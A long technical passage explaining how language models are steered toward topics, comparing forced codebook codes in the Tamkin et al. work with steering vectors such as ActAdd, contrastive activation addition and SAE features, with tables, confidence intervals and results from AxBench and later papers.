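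A more informative test would use the transformer without codebooks, which makes valid transitions 96.77% of the time. A researcher could average its MLP outputs over many tokens in state 40 and over many in state 59, add the difference between the averages whenever the model reads 40, and measure the same divergence. Most of the materials for this test already exist. Mohammad Taufeeque, who co-wrote the paper, has published the state machine on Hugging Face as *TokFSM* and a trained k = 1 model as *TokFSM_k1_codebook_model* (2023).

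## What happens when a topic code is forced?

Forcing topic codes made two language models write about the chosen topic much more often. Tamkin and colleagues tested 11 topics, including dragons and video games. In the larger model, the topic appeared in 75% to 95% of texts with all-codes forcing, compared with 2.5% to 27.5% without forcing. One-code forcing had a smaller effect in that model, and for two of the four topics tested, the increase could have been due to chance.

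### A model of children's stories and a model of Wikipedia

The smaller model has one layer and 21 million parameters. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had already trained it on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories they generated with another language model. The larger one is the 24-layer Wikipedia model, which has 410 million parameters. It belongs to the Pythia series, which was trained on a broad collection of text called the Pile. Tamkin and colleagues finetuned it on WikiText-103, a collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles. For the steering experiments, they used versions with codebooks only on the attention heads and with k = 8.

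The small model trained with its codebooks on about 4.9 billion tokens (100,000 steps of 96 sequences, each up to 512 tokens long). The large model trained on about a tenth as many (20,000 steps of 24 sequences of 1,024 tokens). Without forced codes, both models wrote largely grammatical text, but their factual claims were unreliable.

### Finding codes that follow a topic

Tamkin and colleagues looked for topic codes that were on for more than half the tokens of a text, because an article about football stays on that topic at almost every token. A code for months, by contrast, only has to turn on at a word like "August". They took the idea from earlier work by Tamkin, Dan Jurafsky and Goodman, which linked how quickly activations change along a text to different kinds of linguistic information.

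This filter is strict, since a head selects only 8 of its 10,000 codes at each token, and the average code is therefore on for 0.08% of tokens. If you take the share of a text's tokens that each code in a head is on for, those shares add up to eight, so at most 15 codes per head can be on for more than half of the text. The larger model has 384 heads, so it can still have up to 5,760 candidates per text.

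Codes that are on nearly everywhere, whatever the topic, would also pass. The researchers therefore read the passages where each candidate turned on, and kept only the codes that were often on in other texts about the same topic. For example, a code for fire in the stories model was on at "fire" in a mother's warning that fire is not a toy, and then at all five words of "It can hurt you and". None of those five words is about fire by itself.

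Because of this selection, the experiments covered only topics whose codes the model had learned and the researchers had noticed. A user who wanted texts about beekeeping might find no code for it. Tamkin and colleagues do not report whether they searched for codes for other topics and found none, or forced some and got poor results. Their keyword lists include the names Tom and Sam, apparently for an eighth TinyStories topic, but the results cover only seven.

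### Results for the eleven topics

The researchers forced the topic codes at every token, including those in the prompt, and counted the texts that contained at least one keyword for the topic. The table gives this count as a percentage of all texts, with the number of forced codes in brackets.

| Model | Topic | Nothing forced | One-code forcing | All-codes forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 (18) | 75.0 (4) |
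| Wikipedia, 24 layers | Football | 7.5 | 47.5 (18) | 95.0 (8) |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | Movie | 27.5 | 42.5 (12) | 90.0 (5) |
| Wikipedia, 24 layers | Song | 20.0 | 32.5 (17) | 85.0 (11) |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | Dragon | 2.5 | 65.0 (8) | – |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | Slide | 2.5 | 95.0 (12) | – |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | Friend | 42.5 | 75.0 (9) | – |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | Flower | 0.0 | 90.0 (8) | – |
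| TinyStories, 1 layer | Fire | 2.5 | 100.0 (16) | – |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | Baby | 0.0 | 90.0 (15) | – |
| TinyStories, 1 layer | Princess | 40.0 | 87.5 (14) | – |

On average across the four Wikipedia topics, 14% of texts mentioned the topic without forcing, 44% with one-code forcing and 86% with all-codes forcing. The last column has fewer codes because all-codes forcing uses only one topic code per head.

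Forcing one code worked much better in the stories model. In the Wikipedia model, the 384 heads together select 3,072 codes at each token, and the 18 football codes replace only 0.6% of them. The stories model has a single attention block, so a similar number of codes makes up a far larger share of what its heads produce, and there are no later layers to dilute the effect. Its longer training with codebooks may also have produced cleaner topic codes. A dragon may also be easier to fit into a children's story than a song into an encyclopedia article.

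The spread of the codes over the heads might explain some of the differences between the Wikipedia topics. The song codes are in 11 heads, so one-code forcing replaces only about 1.5 of the eight codes in each head, compared with 4.5 for video games. Songs had the smallest rise and video games had the largest. But the figures for football and movies are nearly equal, at 2.3 and 2.4, and football rose by 40 percentage points while movies rose by 15. Some codes probably influence the output more than others.

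In their summary for FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues write that activating "the code" for a concept, such as dragons, makes the network write about it most of the time. The 65% in the table fits that description, but reaching it took eight codes rather than one.

### Why the topic often arrives late

Forcing a topic can change the meaning of a prompt's opening words. One Wikipedia prompt began "The war was fought". With nothing forced, the model continued with a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1914. With the video-game codes forced, the war became a game and "was only the second game to deal with one-on-one battles". From the opening "The team won", the model normally generated text about a Grand Prix, but with the song codes forced, it generated "The team won the Grammy Awards for Best Gospel Album."

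Tamkin and colleagues point out that even though the codes are forced from the start, the topic often appears only many words into the text, at a point where it fits. The dragon story first introduces Lily, a girl who is excited to go outside, and then continues "She flew over the trees and saw a big, scary dragon", where "dragon" is the 31st word. In the researchers' printed examples for the seven TinyStories topics, the position of the first keyword ranges from the 15th to the 31st word.

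The softmax function could explain the delay, because the same increase in a word's score adds far more to its probability where the word is already plausible. Suppose forcing raises the score of "dragon" by 4 at every token, which multiplies its odds by about 55, though the real increase surely varies from token to token. After "a little girl named", the probability of "dragon" might normally be one in a million. Forcing would raise it to about one in 18,000, and the model would still almost certainly write a name. After "saw a big, scary", the probability might normally be 2%, and forcing would raise it to 53%.

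This is useful because a user doesn't have to choose when the topic comes in. It also means that the percentage of texts with a dragon depends on how long the texts are, since a longer text has more places where a dragon would fit. The researchers report neither the length of the texts behind the percentages nor the prompts they used.

### What the keyword match counts

Tamkin and colleagues call their measure a simple word-based classifier. It checks each text for the keywords on a short list:

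| Topic | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Video game | game |
| Football | football, soccer, goal, stadium, fifa, player, trophy, league |
| Movie | movie, tv, television, film, media |
| Song | song, music, mtv |
| Princess | prince, crown, king, castle |

Each of the other TinyStories topics has a single keyword, the name of the topic itself.

The video-game list is the weakest, because a report on a baseball game also contains the word "game". Only one unsteered text in 40 contained it, so the codes clearly made the model write about games of some kind. But the 75% could include texts about sport. The printed example mentions a new console, which shows only that some of them were about video games. The football list has a similar problem, since basketball also has players and leagues.

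Some of the matches may be parts of longer words. The princess list contains "prince" but not "princess", so a story about a princess would count only if matches inside longer words are allowed. If so, "looking" and "making" also count, because both contain "king". That could be why as many as 40% of the unsteered stories counted as princess stories. Similarly, "immediately" contains "media" and "colleague" contains "league".

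Accidental matches like these occur with or without forcing, so they can't explain the large rises. They mostly make the measure less sensitive, because a text already counted by accident can't be counted again when forcing adds an actual princess. They matter more for small rises, where a few accidental matches could account for much of the difference.

Checking for a keyword also doesn't measure how much of a text is on the topic or whether the text makes sense. One story steered towards slides counts as a success, although its hero is a cake that wants to escape. *AxBench* (2025), a later benchmark for methods of controlling language models, uses a language model to judge long steered texts. Such a judge could distinguish a video game from a baseball game, but it would also make mistakes.

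The researchers could have learned more from the same keywords by checking every set of texts against every list. If the football codes raised the count for "game" as much as the video-game codes did, the codes would be less specific than their labels. The researchers also don't report a test that forced the same number of unrelated codes. This hardly matters for the rarer topics, because no random disturbance would put flowers into 90% of stories when none of the unsteered ones had any. The test would be useful for movies and songs, which appeared fairly often even without steering.

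### How much 40 texts can establish

Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many texts they generated for each percentage, but it was probably 40, because all 26 percentages are multiples of 2.5. If they had generated 80 texts each time, all 26 counts would have had to be even, and the odds against that are more than a million to one.

With only 40 texts, a percentage can vary a lot by chance. The next table gives a 95% interval, in percentage points, for each rise in the Wikipedia model. The intervals are not in the paper; they were calculated from the counts out of 40 using Newcombe's method, a standard method for the difference between two percentages. They treat the texts as independent.

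| Topic | Rise with one-code forcing | 95% interval | Rise with all-codes forcing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 52.5 | 34 to 67 | 72.5 | 54 to 84 |
| Football | 40.0 | 21 to 56 | 87.5 | 71 to 94 |
| Movie | 15.0 | −6 to 34 | 62.5 | 42 to 75 |
| Song | 12.5 | −7 to 31 | 65.0 | 45 to 77 |

The one-code intervals for movies and songs include zero. For movies, 11 of the 40 unsteered texts contained a keyword, compared with 17 of the 40 steered ones. If forcing one code had no effect and the true rate was 35% in both batches, the counts would differ by six or more about one time in five. For songs the difference is five texts, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

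This doesn't mean that one-code forcing failed for these topics. The data are also compatible with a rise of 30 points, and both counts moved in the right direction. Put together, they give 19 texts out of 80 without forcing and 30 out of 80 with it, a gap that chance would produce about 7% of the time. That is suggestive at best, and perhaps less than that, because the researchers may have used the same unsteered texts for both topics. (Their printed examples for video games and football do share one.)

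The intervals for all the other rises are well above zero. With all-codes forcing, the lowest bound of any interval is 42 points. In the stories model, the rise for friends is the least certain, with an interval of 11 to 50 points, followed by princesses with 27 to 63. The lower bounds for the other five topics are at least 44 points.

The percentages are also uncertain. When all codes were forced, 30 of the 40 video game texts mentioned the topic, with an interval from 60% to 86%. Tamkin and colleagues write that "almost all generations" mentioned the topic, which is fair for football but does not fit the video game result as well.

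More texts would settle the doubtful cases with little effort. If the true rates for movies match those in the table, about 155 texts with forcing and 155 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Taufeeque has published what appears to be the necessary model, *pythia410m_wikitext_attn_codebook_model*, on Hugging Face.

### What the topic experiments leave out

Tamkin and colleagues say they did not try to steer sentiment, style or logical flow, and the ICML version adds only pronoun gender. Sentiment would be a harder test than topic because it comes in degrees. A review can be mildly or extremely negative, while a code is only on or off. The researchers also worry that codes might represent such features badly. They suggest that a model could turn on several codes at once, or learn different codes for different degrees of the same feature. Forcing codes for mild and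 strong displeasure, if a model has them, would show whether that works.

The experiments also only added topics and never removed one. To keep a model from writing about football, a user could block the football codes and let each head select its next most similar code instead. This would be easy but might not be enough. Blocking works only if the researchers have found nearly all of the codes that matter, not just some of them as with forcing, and that is hard in a model with so many uninterpreted codes. Other heads could also still use the football words already in the text.

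The researchers also did not force two topics at once, for example to get a song about football. If both topics have codes in the same head, the codes would have to share its eight places. All-codes forcing could perhaps use four copies of each code, but the later layers may never have received such a sum in training. If the codes are in different heads, they do not conflict directly, but the model might still write about one topic and ignore the other.

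Both models were small by 2023 standards, and the researchers tried all-codes forcing only in the larger one. They also trained versions with codebooks on the MLP blocks, where forcing had worked best for the finite-state machine, but they report no topic-steering results for them.

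## How does a steering vector do the same job?

A steering vector shifts an ordinary model's activations instead of replacing them. Researchers can get the vector from two short prompts, many contrasting examples or a sparse autoencoder. In early tests, steering vectors and forced codes could both change the topic of most texts, but the tests differ too much to show which method works better. On a broader benchmark from 2025, simple steering vectors did much worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. Newer methods that train the vector have done much better.

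### One formula for many methods

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, write many of the published methods as the same change to an activation $h$, with a steering vector $v$ and a strength coefficient $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The methods differ mainly in how they obtain $v$ and at which tokens they add it.

Most steering-vector methods add the vector to the residual stream after one layer, whereas Tamkin and colleagues put their codebooks inside the blocks. A steering vector can also be subtracted, an option that forcing a code doesn't offer. If adding $v$ makes a model more flattering, subtracting it should make the model less so.

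### Subtracting one prompt from another

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition (ActAdd), which makes a steering vector from only two prompts. To make a wedding vector, they ran GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) once on the word "weddings" and once on a blank space, recorded the residual stream at the same layer both times, and subtracted the second recording from the first.

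The subtraction gives one vector for each token position in the prompts, and ActAdd adds these vectors to the residual stream at the first tokens of the user's text. If the text is "I went up to my friend and said", ActAdd adds the wedding vector only at "I", and attention heads in later layers carry its effect to the rest of the text.

The second prompt matters. When Turner and colleagues paired "Love" with a blank, the model continued "I hate you because" with more insults. When they paired "Love" with "Hate", it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." The activations for "Love" probably contain a lot unrelated to affection, and subtracting "Hate" removes whatever the two words have in common.

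Most of ActAdd's effect comes from what the earlier layers compute about the words used to build the steering vector. To check whether ActAdd only adds an extra word to the prompt, the researchers took the difference between the model's input embeddings for "Anger" and "Calm", which no layer had processed yet, and added it at layer 20. The text became hardly any angrier. Adding the difference between the two words' activations at layer 20 did produce angry text.

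### Averaging over many examples

A single pair of prompts can differ in more ways than the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, one that shows a behaviour such as flattery and one that shows its opposite. The answer is just a letter, A or B, and the researchers recorded the activation at that letter. With $n$ pairs, the vector is

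$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

where $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour and $h_i^{-}$ the activation for the other answer.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model uses the first for flattery and the second for the letter (1 for A and −1 for B). Two questions might then give these activations:

| Question | Flattering answer | Other answer | Difference |
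|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: (3, 1) | B: (1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | B: (2, −1) | A: (1, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Mean | (2.5, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

Question 1 alone would give the vector (2, 2), which pushes the model towards the letter A as much as towards flattery. The letters cancel in the mean only because the flattering answer is A in one question and B in the other, so a real dataset needs a similar balance. Any other difference that runs through all the pairs stays in the vector. If the model's activation is (0.5, 1) and $\alpha$ is 2, steering with the mean vector changes the activation to (3.5, 1). If $\alpha$ is −2, it becomes (−2.5, 1).

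Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They measured the probability that Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave to answers showing each behaviour. For hallucination, the average over 50 test questions was 54% without steering, 78% with the vector added and 42% with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the average changed little, from 63% without steering to 60% with the vector added and 56% with it subtracted.

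In the version of the method that later benchmarks call DiffMean, researchers average the activations over all the texts that contain a concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. The texts do not have to come in matched pairs.

### Taking a direction from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions with varying weights. Its encoder computes a weight $z_j$ for each feature $j$, and nearly all the weights are zero. Its decoder then multiplies each feature's direction $d_j$ by its weight and adds the results to a constant $b$:

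$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

To steer towards a feature $f$, researchers can use its decoder direction $d_f$ as the steering vector.

As with codes, training produces thousands of SAE features at once, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents. But a feature's weight can take any positive value, and the language model needs no finetuning because the SAE is not part of it.

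Researchers can also set the feature's weight to a chosen value $\alpha$ instead of adding a fixed amount. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer in this way and keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Everything except the term for $f$ then stays the same, so the edit amounts to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

If the feature already has a weight of 30 and the researcher sets it to 100, the edit adds only $70\,d_f$. The size of the edit therefore depends on the text, as it does with one-code forcing.

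### Weddings and other topics on GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues tested in two ways whether ActAdd could change the topic of a text. In the wedding test, they added the wedding vector at one layer at a time, with a coefficient of 1, and had the model continue the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" for 40 tokens. They generated 200 completions for each layer they tested and checked them for nine words, including "marry", "bride" and "honeymoon".

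Without steering, about 2% of the completions contained one of these words. The vector had an effect even at the first layer. The effect grew until layer 6, where more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, and then declined. At very early layers, the model has probably not yet computed much about the word "weddings", and at late ones, few layers remain to process the change.

In a separate analysis, the researchers added the vector at layer 16 and measured the probability of each token in 500 web documents. The probability of "bride" rose about fivefold on average, and that of "wedding" nearly threefold. These increases are moderate, but a 40-token output counts if it contains just one of the words, and each token is another chance for one to appear.

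The wedding prompt was also favourable. The researchers say they chose it to give the model a chance to mention weddings, which people often tell friends about.

In the other test, the researchers used the prompt "Did you know that" and made vectors from single words for a range of topics. They generated 100 completions with each vector and 100 without any, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each text related to the topic. At a coefficient of 2, the share of relevant texts rose by 5 to 20%, presumably percentage points, for every topic except art.

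The smaller of these rises could be due to chance. If 10 of 100 texts were relevant without steering and 15 of 100 with it, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 14 points. A rise of 20 points would clearly not be due to chance.

### Why these results cannot be ranked against topic codes

The table sets both ActAdd tests beside the all-codes forcing of Tamkin and colleagues.

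| | Forced topic codes | ActAdd, weddings | ActAdd, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia, 410 million parameters, finetuned with codebooks | GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters, unchanged | GPT-2-XL, unchanged |
| Measure | A keyword list for each topic | Nine wedding words | GPT-3.5 answers yes or no |
| Texts per result | Probably 40 | 200 | 100 |
| Choice of setting | Codes picked by reading where they turn on | Best layer of the sweep | Coefficient of 2 for all topics |
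| Result | From 14% to 86% on average | From about 2% to over 90% | Up by 5 to 20 |

In the last row, the wedding vector did slightly better than the codes, which did far better than the other vectors. Differences in topic, prompt, layer and measure could easily account for these gaps, because the two ActAdd columns describe the same method on the same model and their results still differ by about 70 points or more.

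The two teams also selected their results differently. Turner and colleagues reported results from the best layer for a topic they chose. Tamkin and colleagues had no layer to tune, but tested only topics for which they had found codes. Each choice favours the method being tested, by an unknown amount.

A vector's effect also depends on how tokens are sampled. In the wedding test, the model could only draw from its most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 30%. Ignoring a penalty on repeated words, a token with a probability of 10% could be impossible to draw, while the top token would be certain if its probability were at least 30%. A modest increase in probability can therefore make a word that never appeared appear every time. Under looser sampling, the same vector might increase the word's frequency less.

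The results show that both methods can bring a topic into most texts under good conditions. Determining which is better would require testing both with the same topics, prompts and judge, ideally on the same model.

### AxBench: 500 concepts and a stricter test

*AxBench* compares steering vectors, prompting and finetuning on a common test, but it doesn't include codes. It covers two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts at each of two layers. The concepts come from published descriptions of SAE features, so each one should have an existing SAE direction. The training data for each concept is 72 responses that include it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary responses from the model to be steered.

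In the detection test, each method scores new texts by how strongly they express the concept. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. To make the test harder, some of the texts without the concept use a related word in another sense.

In the steering test, the model answers ten general instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

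$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, as when a response is entirely about the concept but ignores the instruction. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

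The table gives averages over both models and layers.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained on the examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
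| Linear probe, a simple classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means beat the SAE features on both tests, which is the basis for the paper's claim that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. But neither steered well. A method would score 0.239 if about one in six of its responses earned 1.5 and the rest earned nothing. Prompting scored nearly four times as high, and its lead was largest on the bigger model. ReFT-r1 steers with the same formula as the difference of means, so much of the weakness comes from how researchers obtain the vector rather than from adding it.

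Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer well. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept but the worst in the table at steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

The SAE features were also at a disadvantage because their descriptions came from an automatic labelling process that, as the paper acknowledges, often describes single tokens and misses broader ideas. If a label is wrong, steering with that feature will produce text that doesn't match the label, and the judge will give it no credit.

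### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users give their questions. They took posts from 11 of the site's forums and measured the share of each post's tokens at which a feature was on, then matched features to the tags that these shares predicted best. Tamkin and colleagues had used a similar idea when they looked for codes that stay on through much of a text. For each forum, Jørgensen and Hansen kept up to 50 feature-tag pairs, after removing rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output.

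With these pairs, SAE features steered Gemma-2-9B much better than before, though still not as well as prompting. For several forums, their scores were about equal to the LoRA scores in *AxBench*, which were 0.602 and 0.580 at the two layers tested on this model. SAE features had scored 0.191 and 0.140 in *AxBench*, so the improvement is roughly three- to fourfold, although Jørgensen and Hansen show their own scores only in charts.

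They also used layers 17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31, chose sparser SAEs, and set the feature's weight instead of adding a vector. They tried 20 strengths for each feature and describe choosing the strength separately for each feature as a departure from the original benchmark, but the original paper also reports doing this for each concept.

These changes probably explain little of the gain. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their old labels, the scores were about as low as in the original benchmark. Sparser SAEs also made little difference. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the choice of features and labels.

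The selected features beat random ones even when both kept their old labels, so better features account for some of the gain. But the new concepts are also easier. Prompting scored higher on them too, probably because "baseball" is clearer in a prompt than an automatic description of a feature. Easier concepts don't seem to explain the rest of the gain entirely, since SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the ratings for the concept alone.

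The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their easier concepts. The LoRA scores they used may also have been lower than the method can achieve. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on the benchmark with Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original paper.

Other work confirms that selecting features helps, but the gains are smaller on the original concepts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports higher steering scores on three models after filtering features by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested a filter on the benchmark's own pairs of features and concepts, which had an average score of 0.140 without filtering. The filter raised the score by 23%, averaged over different levels of strictness,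 but the score was still far below that of prompting.

The reply therefore shows that some SAE features steer well, which wasn't visible in the original averages. It doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a user wants, because the researchers chose the concepts to fit the features. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs and could not steer that model well.

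### Trained vectors in 2026

The strongest recent results come from methods that train the intervention. Heyman and Vandeputte started from the effect of a prompt. They ran a model with and without an instruction to be sycophantic and compared its activations on the same response. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a small function $\lambda$ that sets the strength at each token from the activation itself:

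$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v$$

The best versions reportedly compare favourably with prompting on *AxBench*, a clear change from the results of a year earlier. However, training requires examples of successful prompting, so this method imitates good prompts and doesn't remove the need for them.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* also reports a score of 0.867 for a "shift adapter", a trained method that shifts the activations. That is close to LoRA's 0.914 in the same experiment.

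Steering vectors with high average scores can still have problems. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) found that scores varied more with steering vectors than with prompting, so any one vector is less reliable. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the scores of the methods with the strongest steering effects dropped the most when responses also had to meet a strict standard for fluency and following instructions.

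### What each method needs before it can be used

A steering vector needs no retraining of the model, and building one is cheap. Panickssery and colleagues could make a vector in under five minutes on a single graphics processor. Turner and colleagues found most of their prompt pairs within minutes. The examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote for one concept in *AxBench* cost less than a cent. But a user has to repeat the work for every new attribute, and usually for every new model. (Closely related models can be an exception. Vectors from the base version of Llama 2 also worked on the chat version.)

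With codes, most of the work is in the initial finetuning, and switching from football to video games afterwards takes no new examples or training. But the model might have no code for a topic such as beekeeping. A user can always build a steering vector for that topic from two prompts, although it may be as weak as the one for art.

SAE features come ready-made, like codes, and leave the language model unchanged, like other steering vectors. Training an SAE takes a lot of work, but Google has published a collection of trained SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, so users of those models don't need to train their own.

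All of these methods require access to the model's activations. Turner and colleagues point out that companies generally don't offer this access through their APIs, the interfaces that let outside software use a model. Someone who can only send text to a model has to rely on prompting.

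## How is the strength of each intervention set?

A user sets the strength of a steering vector by choosing α. Raising α makes the intended attribute more common up to a point, then damages the text. The useful range differs between models and prompts. Forced codes have no equivalent of α, but a user can make their effect stronger or weaker by changing how many codes to force and where. Tamkin and colleagues tried only two settings, so it is unclear how smoothly the effect grows.

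### What a user of codes still has to choose

Tamkin and colleagues claim that codes save the user two searches. A code has a fixed size, so the user doesn't have to try many magnitudes at each layer. The passages where a code turns on also show which parts of the model respond to a topic, so the user doesn't have to try every layer to find the best place to intervene.

The reconstruction loss pulls the sum of k codes towards the activation it replaces, so a single code makes up a normal share of the head's output. A steering vector has no such built-in size, and *AxBench* tried 14 strengths for every concept.

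The user still has to decide which codes to force, in how many heads, in how many of each head's k places, and at which tokens. For example, the 18 video-game codes sit in four heads with eight places each. If the user picks one code per head, they can put copies of it in 0 to 8 places, which gives nine levels per head, or k + 1 in general. Setting the four heads separately gives 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations. The user could also force the codes at every second token, or only after the prompt.

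The levels are not evenly spaced. If $c_{(1)}, \dots, c_{(k)}$ are the selected codes, ranked from most to least similar to the activation, then m copies of the forced code $c_*$ give the output

$$y_m = m\,c_* + \sum_{i=1}^{k-m} c_{(i)}$$

Each step removes a different code, so its effect depends on the text. The steps change the direction and length of the output. The next table shows these changes for k = 8, assuming that all codes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that the head had not already selected the forced code. The figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in the Tamkin paper.

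| Copies of the forced code | Length of the output | Length relative to normal | Cosine similarity to the forced code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 1.58 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 6.16 | 2.18 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 |

The first four copies mostly turn the output vector towards the forced code, and the last four mostly increase its length. A user who wants a strong effect without an oversized vector might therefore stop at about four copies.

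With all k places filled, the output is √k times as long as normal. If the codes that a head normally selects have an average cosine similarity of $s$, the ratio falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)s}}$$

For k = 8, the ratio is 1.8 when $s$ is 0.2 and 1.3 when $s$ is 0.5. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how similar the codes are, so the true ratio is unknown.

Forcing several different codes for the same topic, as one-code forcing did for video games, should mostly avoid this growth.

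Nine levels of forcing might not produce nine distinct effects on the text, because codebooks in later layers respond in jumps when their input changes. Counting topic words in the published Wikipedia model's output at each value of m would test this. A user could also multiply a forced code by 1.5 or 0.5, but would then have to search for the right magnitude, which codes are supposed to make unnecessary.

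### What the coefficient does to the next token

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what α does in a very simple language model with no attention or MLP blocks. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token. The researchers assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, and that each concept is a separate set of tokens. The steering vector is a difference of means.

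For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after contexts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after contexts without it. A token that is typical of the concept has a high $M$. Adding $\alpha v$ raises each token's score by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels, so the steered probability is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

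Suppose a model has only three tokens and a user steers it towards joy. "Ecstatic" has an $M$ of 3 and a normal probability of 1%, "happy" has an $M$ of 2 and a normal probability of 9%, and "the" has an $M$ of 0 and a normal probability of 90%.

| α | "ecstatic" (%) | "happy" (%) | "the" (%) | Both joy words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 38 | 51 | 49 |
| 2 | 41 | 50 | 9 | 91 |
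| 3 | 69 | 31 | 0.8 | 99.2 |
| 4 | 86 | 14 | 0.05 | 99.95 |

As α increases, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, even though it is a joy word. A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the average $M$ for the model's current predictions. That average rises with α and eventually exceeds the $M$ of every token except the one with the highest $M$. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this "bump", and that tokens outside the concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it.

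The probability of the concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve, as in the last column of the table. Beyond an α of about 2, more strength adds little to the probability of joy and mainly narrows the vocabulary to one word. This may partly explain why strongly steered text is so often repetitive.

They also calculated the effect on cross-entropy, which is the ordinary language-modelling loss. For small α, the average loss on the training data rises by about

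$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(M)\,\alpha^2$$

where the variance is taken over the model's normal predictions and averaged over contexts. In the joy example, the variance is 0.41. An α of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.002 and the share of joy words from 10% to 12%. An α of 0.2 raises the loss by about four times as much, and the share of joy words to 14.5%. Doubling a small coefficient therefore roughly doubles the benefit but quadruples the cost, so gentle steering is cheap.

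When $\alpha$ is very large, real transformers behave differently from the simple model because they normalise the residual stream before computing the final scores. Normalisation discards the vector's length, so once $\alpha v$ is much larger than everything else in the stream, only the direction of $v$ matters. The predictions then no longer depend on the prompt, and the loss levels off. All-codes forcing similarly makes a single head's output independent of the text.

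Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these results on eleven language models, including some with several billion parameters. They built vectors for 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics, each from 500 texts with the concept and 500 without it. Most of the concept's tokens showed the bump. As the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, the loss on a million tokens of web text rose in a U shape and then flattened. The share of responses that a judge model rated as expressing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, the most probable token was sometimes a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated before the concept became dominant.

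When the researchers steered at a middle layer, the tokens that came to dominate were generally not the ones with the highest $M$, contrary to one prediction of the theory. The theory therefore describes the shape of the response well, but a user can't rely on it to choose α.

They suggest choosing α in two steps. The user first finds the largest α at which the model still produces normal text, then searches below it for the value that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in loss within a set limit. This still requires a search, but over a smaller range. The bumps also peak at different values of α in different contexts, so a value that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another.

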